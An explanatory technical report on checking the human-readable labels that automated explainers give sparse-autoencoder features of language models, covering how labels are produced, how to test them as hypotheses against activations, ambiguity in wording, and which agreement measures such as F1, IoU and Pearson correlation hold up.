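# Validating Human-Readable Labels of Neural Network Features Against Activation Data

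## Features, activations and where labels come from

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The people who build a network choose how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One widely used approach splits the network's internal activity into thousands of numbered parts, called features, and attaches a short description to each, such as "terms related to mathematics". This description is called a label, though many papers say "explanation" or "interpretation". A label is a claim about which texts make the feature active, so anyone who can run the model can check it by feeding the model texts. The claim usually comes from a second language model that has looked at a few dozen snippets at most, so it can easily be wrong.

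### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and from earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the list. The model's internal state at a given token and point in the stack is the list at that point. In GPT-2 Small, an old, small OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, the state is 768 numbers long.

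Layers also contain neurons, units that each output a single number. One way to label a neuron is to collect texts on which its number is high and see what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

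The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can use far more than 512 properties of text. It can represent more of them if the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since recording one property slightly changes the readings for others, but the interference stays small as long as few properties occur at the same time. Each neuron then contributes to many directions. This account comes from a study of tiny artificial networks in which polysemantic neurons did form. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes some of the study's results as likely to carry over to real models and others as much less certain.

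Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one property. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text with four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one property, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for two, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two properties.

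### The sparse autoencoder

If neurons are the wrong units, one can look for better ones. The most widely adopted tool for that, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. Its encoder turns the state x into a list of feature values f:

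f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the state from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of numbers, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of numbers, all learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of f is one feature. The entry's value on a token is the feature's activation on that token, and the feature is active when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction, which the decoder adds to the state for each unit of activation. An autoencoder's features together make up its dictionary.

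Suppose a toy state x = (3, 0.4) is encoded with a dictionary of three features. The rows of W_enc are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the columns of W_dec are the same three directions. Every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is (0.4, 0.3). Before ReLU, the feature values are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and −2.12 − 0.5 = −2.62. ReLU keeps the first and zeroes the other two, so f = (2.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + (0.4, 0.3) = (2.9, 0.3), which is close to x but not equal to it.

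Switching on the second feature too, with f = (2.6, 0.1, 0), would reconstruct the state exactly but give a higher training loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) defines this loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, α times the sum of the activations. With α = 0.2, the sparse answer has a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.52. The exact answer has no reconstruction error, but its loss is 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54. Training therefore pushes the second feature towards zero, despite the small error this leaves.

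Real dictionaries work the same way on a larger scale. According to Kim and colleagues, typically under 1% of features are active on any one input, and the share can be much lower. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. On average, 30 to 66 of those features are active at once, depending on the layer. Sparsity also makes it possible to break a state into features. Because there are more features than numbers in the state, infinitely many combinations of features would rebuild the same state, and only the requirement that few be active at a time narrows the choice.

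Neither equation includes human concepts, so the features come out of training with numbers but no names. It is an open question whether they are real parts of the model or just a convenient way of describing it, and Bricken and colleagues take no position.

### What a feature identifier contains

Researchers share many of these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, an open-source site whose *Introduction* describes it as a "public database of data from inside models". Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that each feature's identifier lists the model, then the dictionary, then the index.

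One Neuronpedia entry has the identifier gpt2-small@2-res-jb:20841. The first part is the model. The "2" is the layer, counted from 0, and the entry's configuration shows that the autoencoder takes the state entering that layer. "Res" means residual stream, the technical name for the running state, and "jb" stands for Joseph Bloom, under whose name the dictionary appears. The last number is the feature's position among the dictionary's 24,576 features, which is 32 for each of the state's 768 numbers. The Hugging Face release description, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, lists twelve such dictionaries, each trained on 300 million tokens of web text.

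The index alone does not identify a feature. It is a position in a list whose order is arbitrary, as Cunningham and colleagues remark of their own dictionary. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* includes a recent label for index 0 in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary, which is about forms of the word "notice". One layer up, Neuronpedia labels index 0 "mathematical equations involving variables and functions". In a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, index 0 is about the United Kingdom. An index can still be ambiguous when the model and layer are given, because Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists six separate releases of sparse autoencoders for that model, from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others.

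A label can't replace a feature's identifier, because different features can have the same label. In Bloom's dictionaries, feature 5424 at layer 0 and feature 9760 at layer 5 are both labeled "references to mathematics and math-related topics". Their activations differ, so testing the label on one feature doesn't show whether it fits the other.

### How an explainer writes a label

Reading examples by hand is impractical for 24,576 features, let alone 131,000. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the examples for neurons, and much of the later practice derives from their method. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record the feature's activation on every token. They then put the snippets with the strongest activations into a prompt, ask a language model, called the explainer, what the snippets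 have in common, and store the phrase it returns as the feature's label. According to the research group EleutherAI, the original format put each token on its own line with its activation next to it.

Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens and gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, forty snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath. A million labels cost about $200 to produce this way. Their prompt includes a worked example in which snippets containing "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" lead to the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". They also instructed the explainer to be concise, not to list alternative interpretations, and to leave out uninformative examples. These instructions are sensible if the aim is a readable phrase, but they remove any uncertainty the explainer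 might have expressed, and the reader gets no count of the snippets that didn't fit.

Feature 20841 has two labels in its entry, which show how much a label can depend on the explainer. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "lists of items related to different categories like fashion, food, countries, and intolerance", while GPT-4o-mini wrote "diverse categories of products and social issues". If the first label is right, a bare list of countries should activate the feature and an essay about a single social issue should not. If the second is right, the essay is more likely than the list to activate it. The entry shows that the feature raises the score of the token " etc" most, which makes the list interpretation seem more likely. Neither explainer had that information, because the labelling method used for both works from activating text alone.

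Two explainers given the same examples can agree on a label that is wrong. Neuronpedia lists feature 10095 in the same dictionary as "various types or categories of things mentioned in the text" and as "references to various categories or classifications". But the tokens the feature promotes include "etter", "etting" and "faces", which look like the endings of "typesetter", "typesetting" and "typefaces". The feature may just be tracking the word "type" or "types", rather than the idea of categories.

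The label also changes with the evidence in the prompt. A newer method, documented in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, supplies 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the ten tokens the feature promotes most, and the tokens that come directly after the peak. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B, taken from a transcoder (a close relative of the sparse autoencoder), that the old method labelled "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8", because the next token in every snippet was an 8. Lin, who runs these tools, says that automatic labelling often fails.

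Neuronpedia reports that feature 39 of Bloom's layer 2 dictionary is active on 0.000% of tokens. With no activations to explain, GPT-4-Turbo replied that "neuron 4 did not activate for any tokens in the provided examples". The site stored this reply as the feature's label, including the wrong feature number. Other language models can grade labels afterwards, but the database initially stores whatever the explainer returns.

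### What the strongest examples leave out

Feature 20841 is active on about 1% of tokens. Its entry draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature is active on roughly 31,000 of them. An explainer that receives only the few dozen strongest examples gets none of the weak ones, which can look quite different.

Bricken and colleagues found that for a feature that responds to Arabic script, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script where its activation was above 5, but only 25% were where it was barely active. Someone reading only the top snippets would miss the non-Arabic tokens. The problem is worse with neurons, and the same researchers warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples. For images, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a feature that is associated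 with green, court-like surfaces and line markings at low values and with a tennis ball at high ones. In *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, Neuronpedia's founders gave this problem as their reason for letting visitors run new text through a feature.

Adding weaker examples to the prompt helps, but not always. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got a label about the concept of a buffer from the top snippets. Snippets from the whole activation range produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and it predicted the feature's activity better. For another feature, the top snippets produced a clear label about food, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that predicted almost nothing. Some recent work mixes the two approaches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to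 ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero range.

Adding weakly activating examples, however, still doesn't show the explainer any text on which the feature did not fire. The Arabic feature fails to fire on plenty of Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues found five cases of the prefix "al-" where it did not fire and a different Arabic feature did. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes, but far from all of them, with separate features for the ones in words like "we'll" and "don't". An explainer that sees only snippets where the feature fired can't tell whether the feature misses half of the concept's other occurrences.

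Texts on which a feature stays inactive matter just as much for choosing between rival labels. Suppose every snippet in the prompt is a list of foods. Then "lists", "food", "lists of food" and even "sentences with many commas" all fit equally well. To separate them, the explainer would need a list without food, or a recipe without a list, on which the feature stayed inactive. Some researchers have started to supply such texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer a bin of documents on which the feature never became active, alongside bins of increasing activation strength. The method behind the two labels of feature 20841 has no such bin, so neither explainer could check whether, for example, a list of chemical elements leaves the feature at zero.

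## A label as a testable hypothesis

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) turn a label into a testable hypothesis by treating it as the name of a set of strings. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", as well as less direct expressions such as "the year before 2002". The hypothesis is that the feature is active on every string in the set and on no others. Huang and colleagues worked with neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, but the same definition works for sparse autoencoder features.

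### "All and only"

Write S(E) for the set of strings that a label E names, and a(q) for the feature's activation on an input q. S(E) is infinite, because there is always another roundabout way to refer to a year, so nobody can test all of it. Huang and colleagues therefore state the claim for a finite test set Q:

for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E).

Q must include some members of S(E) and some strings outside it. Their example for the years label is the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75". The "all" part of the claim is false if the feature is inactive on "2001", and the "only" part is false if it is active on "pizza". The choice of Q matters because a feature that responds to every four-digit number would pass this example test. Q would have to include a string like "1999" to detect the error.

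The two parts also require different ways of finding texts. For the "all" part, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit a label and had it write a sentence around each one. For the "only" part, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the label. They ran both tests on 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the grading scheme of Bills and colleagues. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the labels. They had removed ambiguous sentences, so loose wording probably doesn't explain much of the error.

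Strictly speaking, one error makes an "all and only" claim false, and I-don't-know-how-few labels would survive that standard.

Researchers usually measure how wrong a label is. One such measure is sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active on texts that contain the concept.

### Three claims in one phrase

The label "war" could be a claim about a feature's inputs, that texts about war activate it. It could be a claim about outputs, that the feature makes the model more likely to write about war. Or it could be a claim about the feature's role, that the model uses it to compute something about wars.

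The text that activates a feature can differ in topic from the words the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and that promotes words about war. The combination makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither "business competition" nor "war" would describe both the feature's inputs and its outputs.

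A claim about a feature's role goes further, because it concerns what the rest of the model does with the feature's value. Huang and colleagues point out that a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers could both be labeled "numerical values". They also distinguish the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. A neuron could be active on every year in a text without helping the model complete "The year after 2000 is".

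Activation data provide direct evidence only about the input claim. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of an input-based label as approximating, in human-readable form, the function that maps an input to the activation. That function does not involve the model's output.

Activation data are weak evidence of how a feature affects the model's outputs. For 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared a label written from activating texts with a label written from the tokens the feature promotes. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was a more general version of the other, or the two described different aspects that made sense together. The comparison used only labels that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs, so bad labels probably don't explain the differences. Activation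 data can also rule out some roles for a feature, since a feature that stays at zero throughout a task contributes nothing to it, but they can't establish what role a feature plays.

### What to settle before the test

Even a pure input claim leaves several choices open, and each of them can change the verdict.

Whether a label passes a test can depend on the activation threshold. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. If a researcher requires 90%, the label "Arabic script" fails with a threshold of zero but passes with a threshold of 5, where the share is 98%. However, the higher threshold also counts Arabic text that activates the feature weakly as a miss. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose whether the label passes.

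Another choice is whether to judge single tokens or whole texts. GPT-style models often split an Arabic character into two tokens, and Bricken and colleagues' feature typically fires only on the last one. Judging single tokens therefore produces many apparent misses, which disappear if one active token is enough for the whole text to count as active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the highest activation in each sentence, reasoning that a feature might well respond strongly to one token and not to the rest.

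Taking the maximum makes false positives more likely in long texts, though. If a feature were active on a random 1% of tokens, it would be active somewhere in about 18% of 20-token texts and 72% of 128-token texts. Real activations cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but texts that fit the label and texts that don't should still be about equally long.

Researchers disagree about how much text a label should describe. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) computes one activation for each 128-token passage and tells the explainer not to look for a trigger token. The grading prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), however, tells the judge not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. A label like "cooking" could therefore do well under the first method and badly under the second.

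The range of texts used to test a label also matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) argues that a label describing content implies the feature will be active on that content however it is written. Karne tested this on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, using features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, the deepest layer tested, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. They missed Serbian more often in Cyrillic (34.6%) than in Latin script (25.6%), although text can be converted mechanically between the two scripts. A feature labelled "political leaders", for example, missed a sentence only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic.

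Karne read activations only at the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier in the sentence. The results could also refute the label "political leaders" only if it was meant to cover Serbian, not just English web text. The same problem arises within English. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an older Google language model. The examples that activated this neuron most strongly suggested different concepts in different datasets, and the paper recommends running experiments on more than one dataset.

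Finally, testing a label requires saying what result would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require explanations in this field to be falsifiable, meaning that they come with testable predictions. Some tests are very easy to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. Suppose the activations are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 in the first group and 1 on every sentence in the second. The averages are 2 and 1, so the label passes. With a threshold of zero, however, the "all and only" claim is wrong on nine of the ten sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the looser criterion to compare labelling methods over thousands of features, which is reasonable, but passing it is weak evidence for any one label.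 Oikarinen and colleagues add that the test texts should be different from the ones used to write the label.

### When the wording allows several readings

Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It might mean periods alone, or all sentence-ending punctuation with periods as the main example. Suppose someone tests it on ten sentences that end in a period and ten that end in a question mark, and the feature is active on all the periods and none of the question marks. If the label means periods alone, all 20 of its predictions are correct. If it includes question marks, only 10 are correct, which is no better than chance.

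The phrase "related to" is at least as troublesome, and appears in more than 30% of the labels produced by Bills and colleagues. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 Small feature with the labels "words related to the Arabic language" and "references to the Arabic language". The sentence "She is learning Arabic" fits both labels, but a sentence containing the borrowed word "inshallah" arguably fits only the first. Even "between" is ambiguous, so Huang and colleagues had to decide that "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

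| Label | One reading | Another reading | A text that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods | periods only | any mark that ends a sentence | "Are you coming?" |
| years between 2000 and 2003 | 2001 and 2002 | 2000 to 2003 | "She moved in 2003" |
| mentions of pizza and related food items | pizza and its ingredients | Italian food in general | "We ordered tiramisu" |
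| words related to the prefix "an" | words starting with those letters | words with a negative prefix | "unhappy" |

This does mislead people. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts feature labels and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. One label was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". A participant took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature needed. Another label described the phrase "expected to" and added that it indicates anticipation. For the near miss, a participant wrote a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase, but the feature activated strongly on it.

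The remedy is to write down the intended reading before running the test, or to test each reading as a separate hypothesis. In the punctuation example, testing the readings separately would show that "periods" is the better label. A vague label is hard to refute because some reading of it will fit almost any result. Under the grading prompt in *SAEVerbalizer*, a vague umbrella label scores 2 points out of 5.

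### Rival labels

A label can pass a test that a different label would also pass. The usual alternatives are a broader concept, a narrower concept, and a surface cue, which is a word, symbol or stylistic pattern that tends to accompany the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a made-up neuron and six pictures to show how a label can be too broad or too narrow. The neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" predicts all six results correctly. "Animal" is too broad, but it fits every picture that activates the neuron and fails only on the other three. "Dog" is right about both dogs and wrong only about the cat, which activates the neuron but falls outside the label. Testing a label therefore takes inactive examples, which can show that it is too broad, and active examples outside the label, which can show that it is too narrow.

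Huang and colleagues examined a neuron labeled "days of the week" and found that it was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". It also failed to activate on some days that did not follow "on". A label such as "a day or an internet platform after 'on'" explains both kinds of error. This label may be incomplete, because their successful examples for "days of the week" include a sentence with "every Wednesday evening", where the day does not follow "on". But it makes better predictions than the original label, and collecting more sentences of the form "on Tuesday" would not have revealed it.

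In another case, the label was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers swapped each adjective for its opposite, turning a "negligible" impact into a "drastic" one, and the neuron stayed about as active, so a broader label about the size or importance of something fits better. Choosing between two labels requires texts on which their predictions differ. Unrelated texts would not have helped here, because both labels predict no activity on them.

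It is tempting to rescue a failed label by adding an exception, as in "days of the week, and also Google and Facebook after 'on'". Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to think about such repairs. They score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E),

where P(x | E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data x, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises this score. Each exception improves the fit to past data but also adds complexity. The formula can't settle arguments about English labels without an agreed measure of their complexity, so it is more of a guide than a procedure. A repaired label still needs new texts, because the old ones have already shaped it.

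Some automated systems now consider competing hypotheses for a feature. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model write several numbered hypotheses, including positive and negative cases, and then review the test results for gaps and contradictions. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ranks competing hypotheses against real activations and counts how many it has tried. The count is useful because, with enough attempts, some label will fit a small test set by luck.

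Public databases sometimes display competing labels for a feature without choosing between them. One feature on Neuronpedia has the labels "Arabic prefixes" and, roughly, Arabic words about professions and careers. Most of the tokens it promotes begin with the Arabic article "al-", which seems to favour the first label, but this is evidence about the feature's outputs. To decide between the labels as claims about which inputs activate the feature, one could test Arabic words that have the prefix but are unrelated to work, and words about work that lack the prefix.

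### Would a formal description be better?

Huang and colleagues suspect that natural language is the wrong medium for labels. Vague language works in conversation because people can ask each other what they meant, but someone reading a stored label can't. Explainers could use a less ambiguous subset of English, but readers would need training to interpret it. The researchers argue that in that case it may be better to use an existing formalism, such as a programming language.

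Labels need to be readable as well as testable, and Boggust and colleagues tried to achieve both with a notation they call semantic regexes. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, and a "field" matches members of a category. For example, a label about hours becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, and every participant who saw it included "p.m." in the phrases they wrote. These descriptions were about as accurate as plain-language labels and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. They were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's examples, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the plain-language methods.

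Participants did as well or better with the notation on 9 of 12 features, after only a short description and one example. This weakens the worry that readers need training to use the notation, although the participants were AI experts, who are not typical readers. They did clearly better with plain language on two features. One of these was active on days of the week inside full sentences, but the short label `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

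The notation fixes how the parts of a label combine, but the parts are still English words. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that is active on names like "Taylor Swift", but a reader could wrongly expect it to be active on "guitarist" too. Some concepts can be defined formally. Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic feature with a score computed from character codes, and Huang and colleagues used a program to check labels about spelling. But Bricken and colleagues note that a simple computational test for a concept like text about fantasy games would be difficult to write. Their formal test for DNA sequences was less sensitive than the feature because it missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation. For concepts like these, the practical option is to keep the readable label and record the chosen interpretation with it, including the threshold, the unit, the range of texts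 and a few borderline examples marked as in or out.

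## Measuring agreement between a label and activations

Once a researcher has decided how to interpret a label and chosen an activation threshold and test texts, each text falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the concept is present and whether the feature is active. Most measures of agreement are fractions calculated from the sizes of these groups. The choice of fraction matters because several popular ones give a near-perfect score to a label that is much too broad or much too narrow.

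### Four counts

Suppose someone tests the label "mathematics" on 1,000 texts, 50 of which are about mathematics, and gets these made-up results:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 40 hits (H) | 10 misses (M) | 50 |
| Concept absent | 60 false alarms (F) | 890 correct silences (Q) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow directly:

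| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | H / (H + M) | 40/50 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | F / (F + Q) | 60/950 = 6.3% |
| Positive predictive value | H / (H + F) | 40/100 = 40% |
| F1 | 2H / (2H + M + F) | 80/150 = 0.53 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | H / (H + M + F) | 40/110 = 0.36 |

The same 60 false alarms make up about 6% of the 950 texts without the concept but 60% of the 100 activations. Both figures are correct, but the positive predictive value also depends on how common the concept is among the test texts.

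F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is low if either of them is low. IoU is the number of texts that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank labels in the same order and there is little point in reporting both. Huang and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.56 for their 300 highly rated neuron labels, and 0.00 when they paired neurons with labels at random.

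Neither F1 nor IoU uses the 890 correct silences. Plain accuracy, (H + Q) / 1,000, does, and it is 93% here. But a label that fits no text would still get 90%, because the feature is silent on 900 of the 1,000 texts.

F1 does not show whether the errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. If there were 60 misses and 10 false alarms instead of 10 misses and 60 false alarms, F1 would still be 0.53, but the feature would miss most texts about mathematics. Sensitivity and positive predictive value should therefore appear next to F1.

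### Measures that use activation strength

The four counts treat a barely active feature and a strongly active one alike. The simplest measure that doesn't is the mean activation difference:

D = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on the other texts).

The test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues passes a label if the texts written to activate the feature have a higher average activation than the other texts, meaning that D, the difference between the two averages, is above zero. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses a similar score, has a language model write one set of texts that should activate the feature strongly and another that should not. It then takes the highest activation in each text and compares the averages of the two sets. D is in the same units as the activations, so a difference of 3 could be large for one feature and trivial for another.

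Pearson correlation gets rid of the units. Let a_i be the activation on text i, and let c_i be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not (or the share of human raters who found it). Then, over n texts,

r = (1/n) Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are averages and σ_a and σ_c are standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. If every c_i is 0 or 1 and a share p of the texts contains the concept, the formula simplifies to

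r = D √(p(1 − p)) / σ_a.

Pearson correlation is thus the mean activation difference, adjusted for how much the activations vary and how many texts the label covers. In the earlier example, the texts the label covers have activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the other five texts each have an activation of 1, so D is 1 but r is only 0.17.

### One word, several quantities

Precision and recall can swap meanings between papers, so readers should check how each paper defines them. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction about the feature. Their precision is the share of strings fitting the label on which the neuron is active, which is sensitivity in the table above. Their recall is the share of activating strings that fit the label, which is positive predictive value. Oikarinen and colleagues follow the same convention, but they call the choice arbitrary and note that other papers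 use the opposite one.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, uses the opposite convention. It treats the feature as a classifier that detects the concept, so "precision" is positive predictive value and "recall" is sensitivity.

"Specificity" is even easier to misread. In medical statistics and most textbooks, it means one minus the false-positive rate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, uses it to mean how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which is positive predictive value. In the mathematics example, specificity would be 94% by the textbook definition and 40% by the paper's.

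| Quantity | Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, H / (H + M) | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| Positive predictive value, H / (H + F) | recall | precision | specificity |

"Sensitivity" also has more than one meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses it for whether a feature stays active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. This definition doesn't involve the label, so a feature could be very sensitive in this sense and still have a completely wrong label. The names of the errors can also be reversed. Huang and colleagues call it a Type I error when a text fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, while someone who thinks of the feature as a test for the concept would call that a Type II error.

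### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues made up a neuron that is active on the two dogs and the cat among six animal pictures, and scored four candidate labels for it. Their example shows how each measure is affected when a label is too broad or too narrow. This report adds F1, calculated from the same six pictures.

| Label | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
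| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Sensitivity is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the neuron is active on every picture that fits them. Sensitivity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer "pet", and even a label as narrow as the name of one particular dog could get a perfect score. Positive predictive value doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. It is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and would be perfect for "picture" too. Only F1 and IoU give "pet" a higher score than all the other labels.

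Perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only positive predictive value, the share of activating inputs that the label fits. If a neuron responds only to pets, the label "animal" therefore scores as well as "pet". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a feature from OpenAI's work that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every one of those activations, but the feature ignores most other uses of the word. They expect this kind of error to get worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

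Measures of agreement can favour different labels when activations are graded. Suppose the neuron's activations are 10 and 6 on the dogs, 2 on the cat and 0 on the rest. "Pet" still matches exactly when the neuron is active, but "dog" has a higher Pearson correlation (0.93 against 0.79) and a larger mean activation difference (7.5 against 6). I don't think either result is a mistake, because "dog" is a better guide to how strongly the neuron responds and "pet" is a better guide to whether it responds at all. A correlation below 1 also doesn't prove a label wrong, since a yes-or-no label can't account for variation among the texts that fit it.

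### Testing the measures themselves

Six pictures can't show how common these problems are, so Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures systematically. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces an evaluation to two lists of equal length, one with the neuron's activation on each input and one recording whether the concept is present. Most earlier evaluations fit this form but differ in the measure, the source of the concept judgments, the unit (a whole input, a token or a pixel), and the data. Holding the last three fixed lets researchers compare the measures alone.

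The researchers put 18 measures through two tests, both starting from the concept that best matches a neuron. The missing labels test removes each "present" judgment with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks random inputs as "present" until the number of "present" judgments roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change makes the label worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a measure passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001 more than 90% of the time. The researchers used real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

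Five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The table gives the share of real neurons on which the score fell for these five and for some common measures that failed.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
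| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.7% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Pearson, strongest plus random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept score than a random silent one, counting ties as half. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation on ranks. The last row concerns a sampling method rather than a different formula. Pearson correlation passes on a uniform sample but fails if half the inputs come from the neuron's strongest activations, as in some scores produced by language models.

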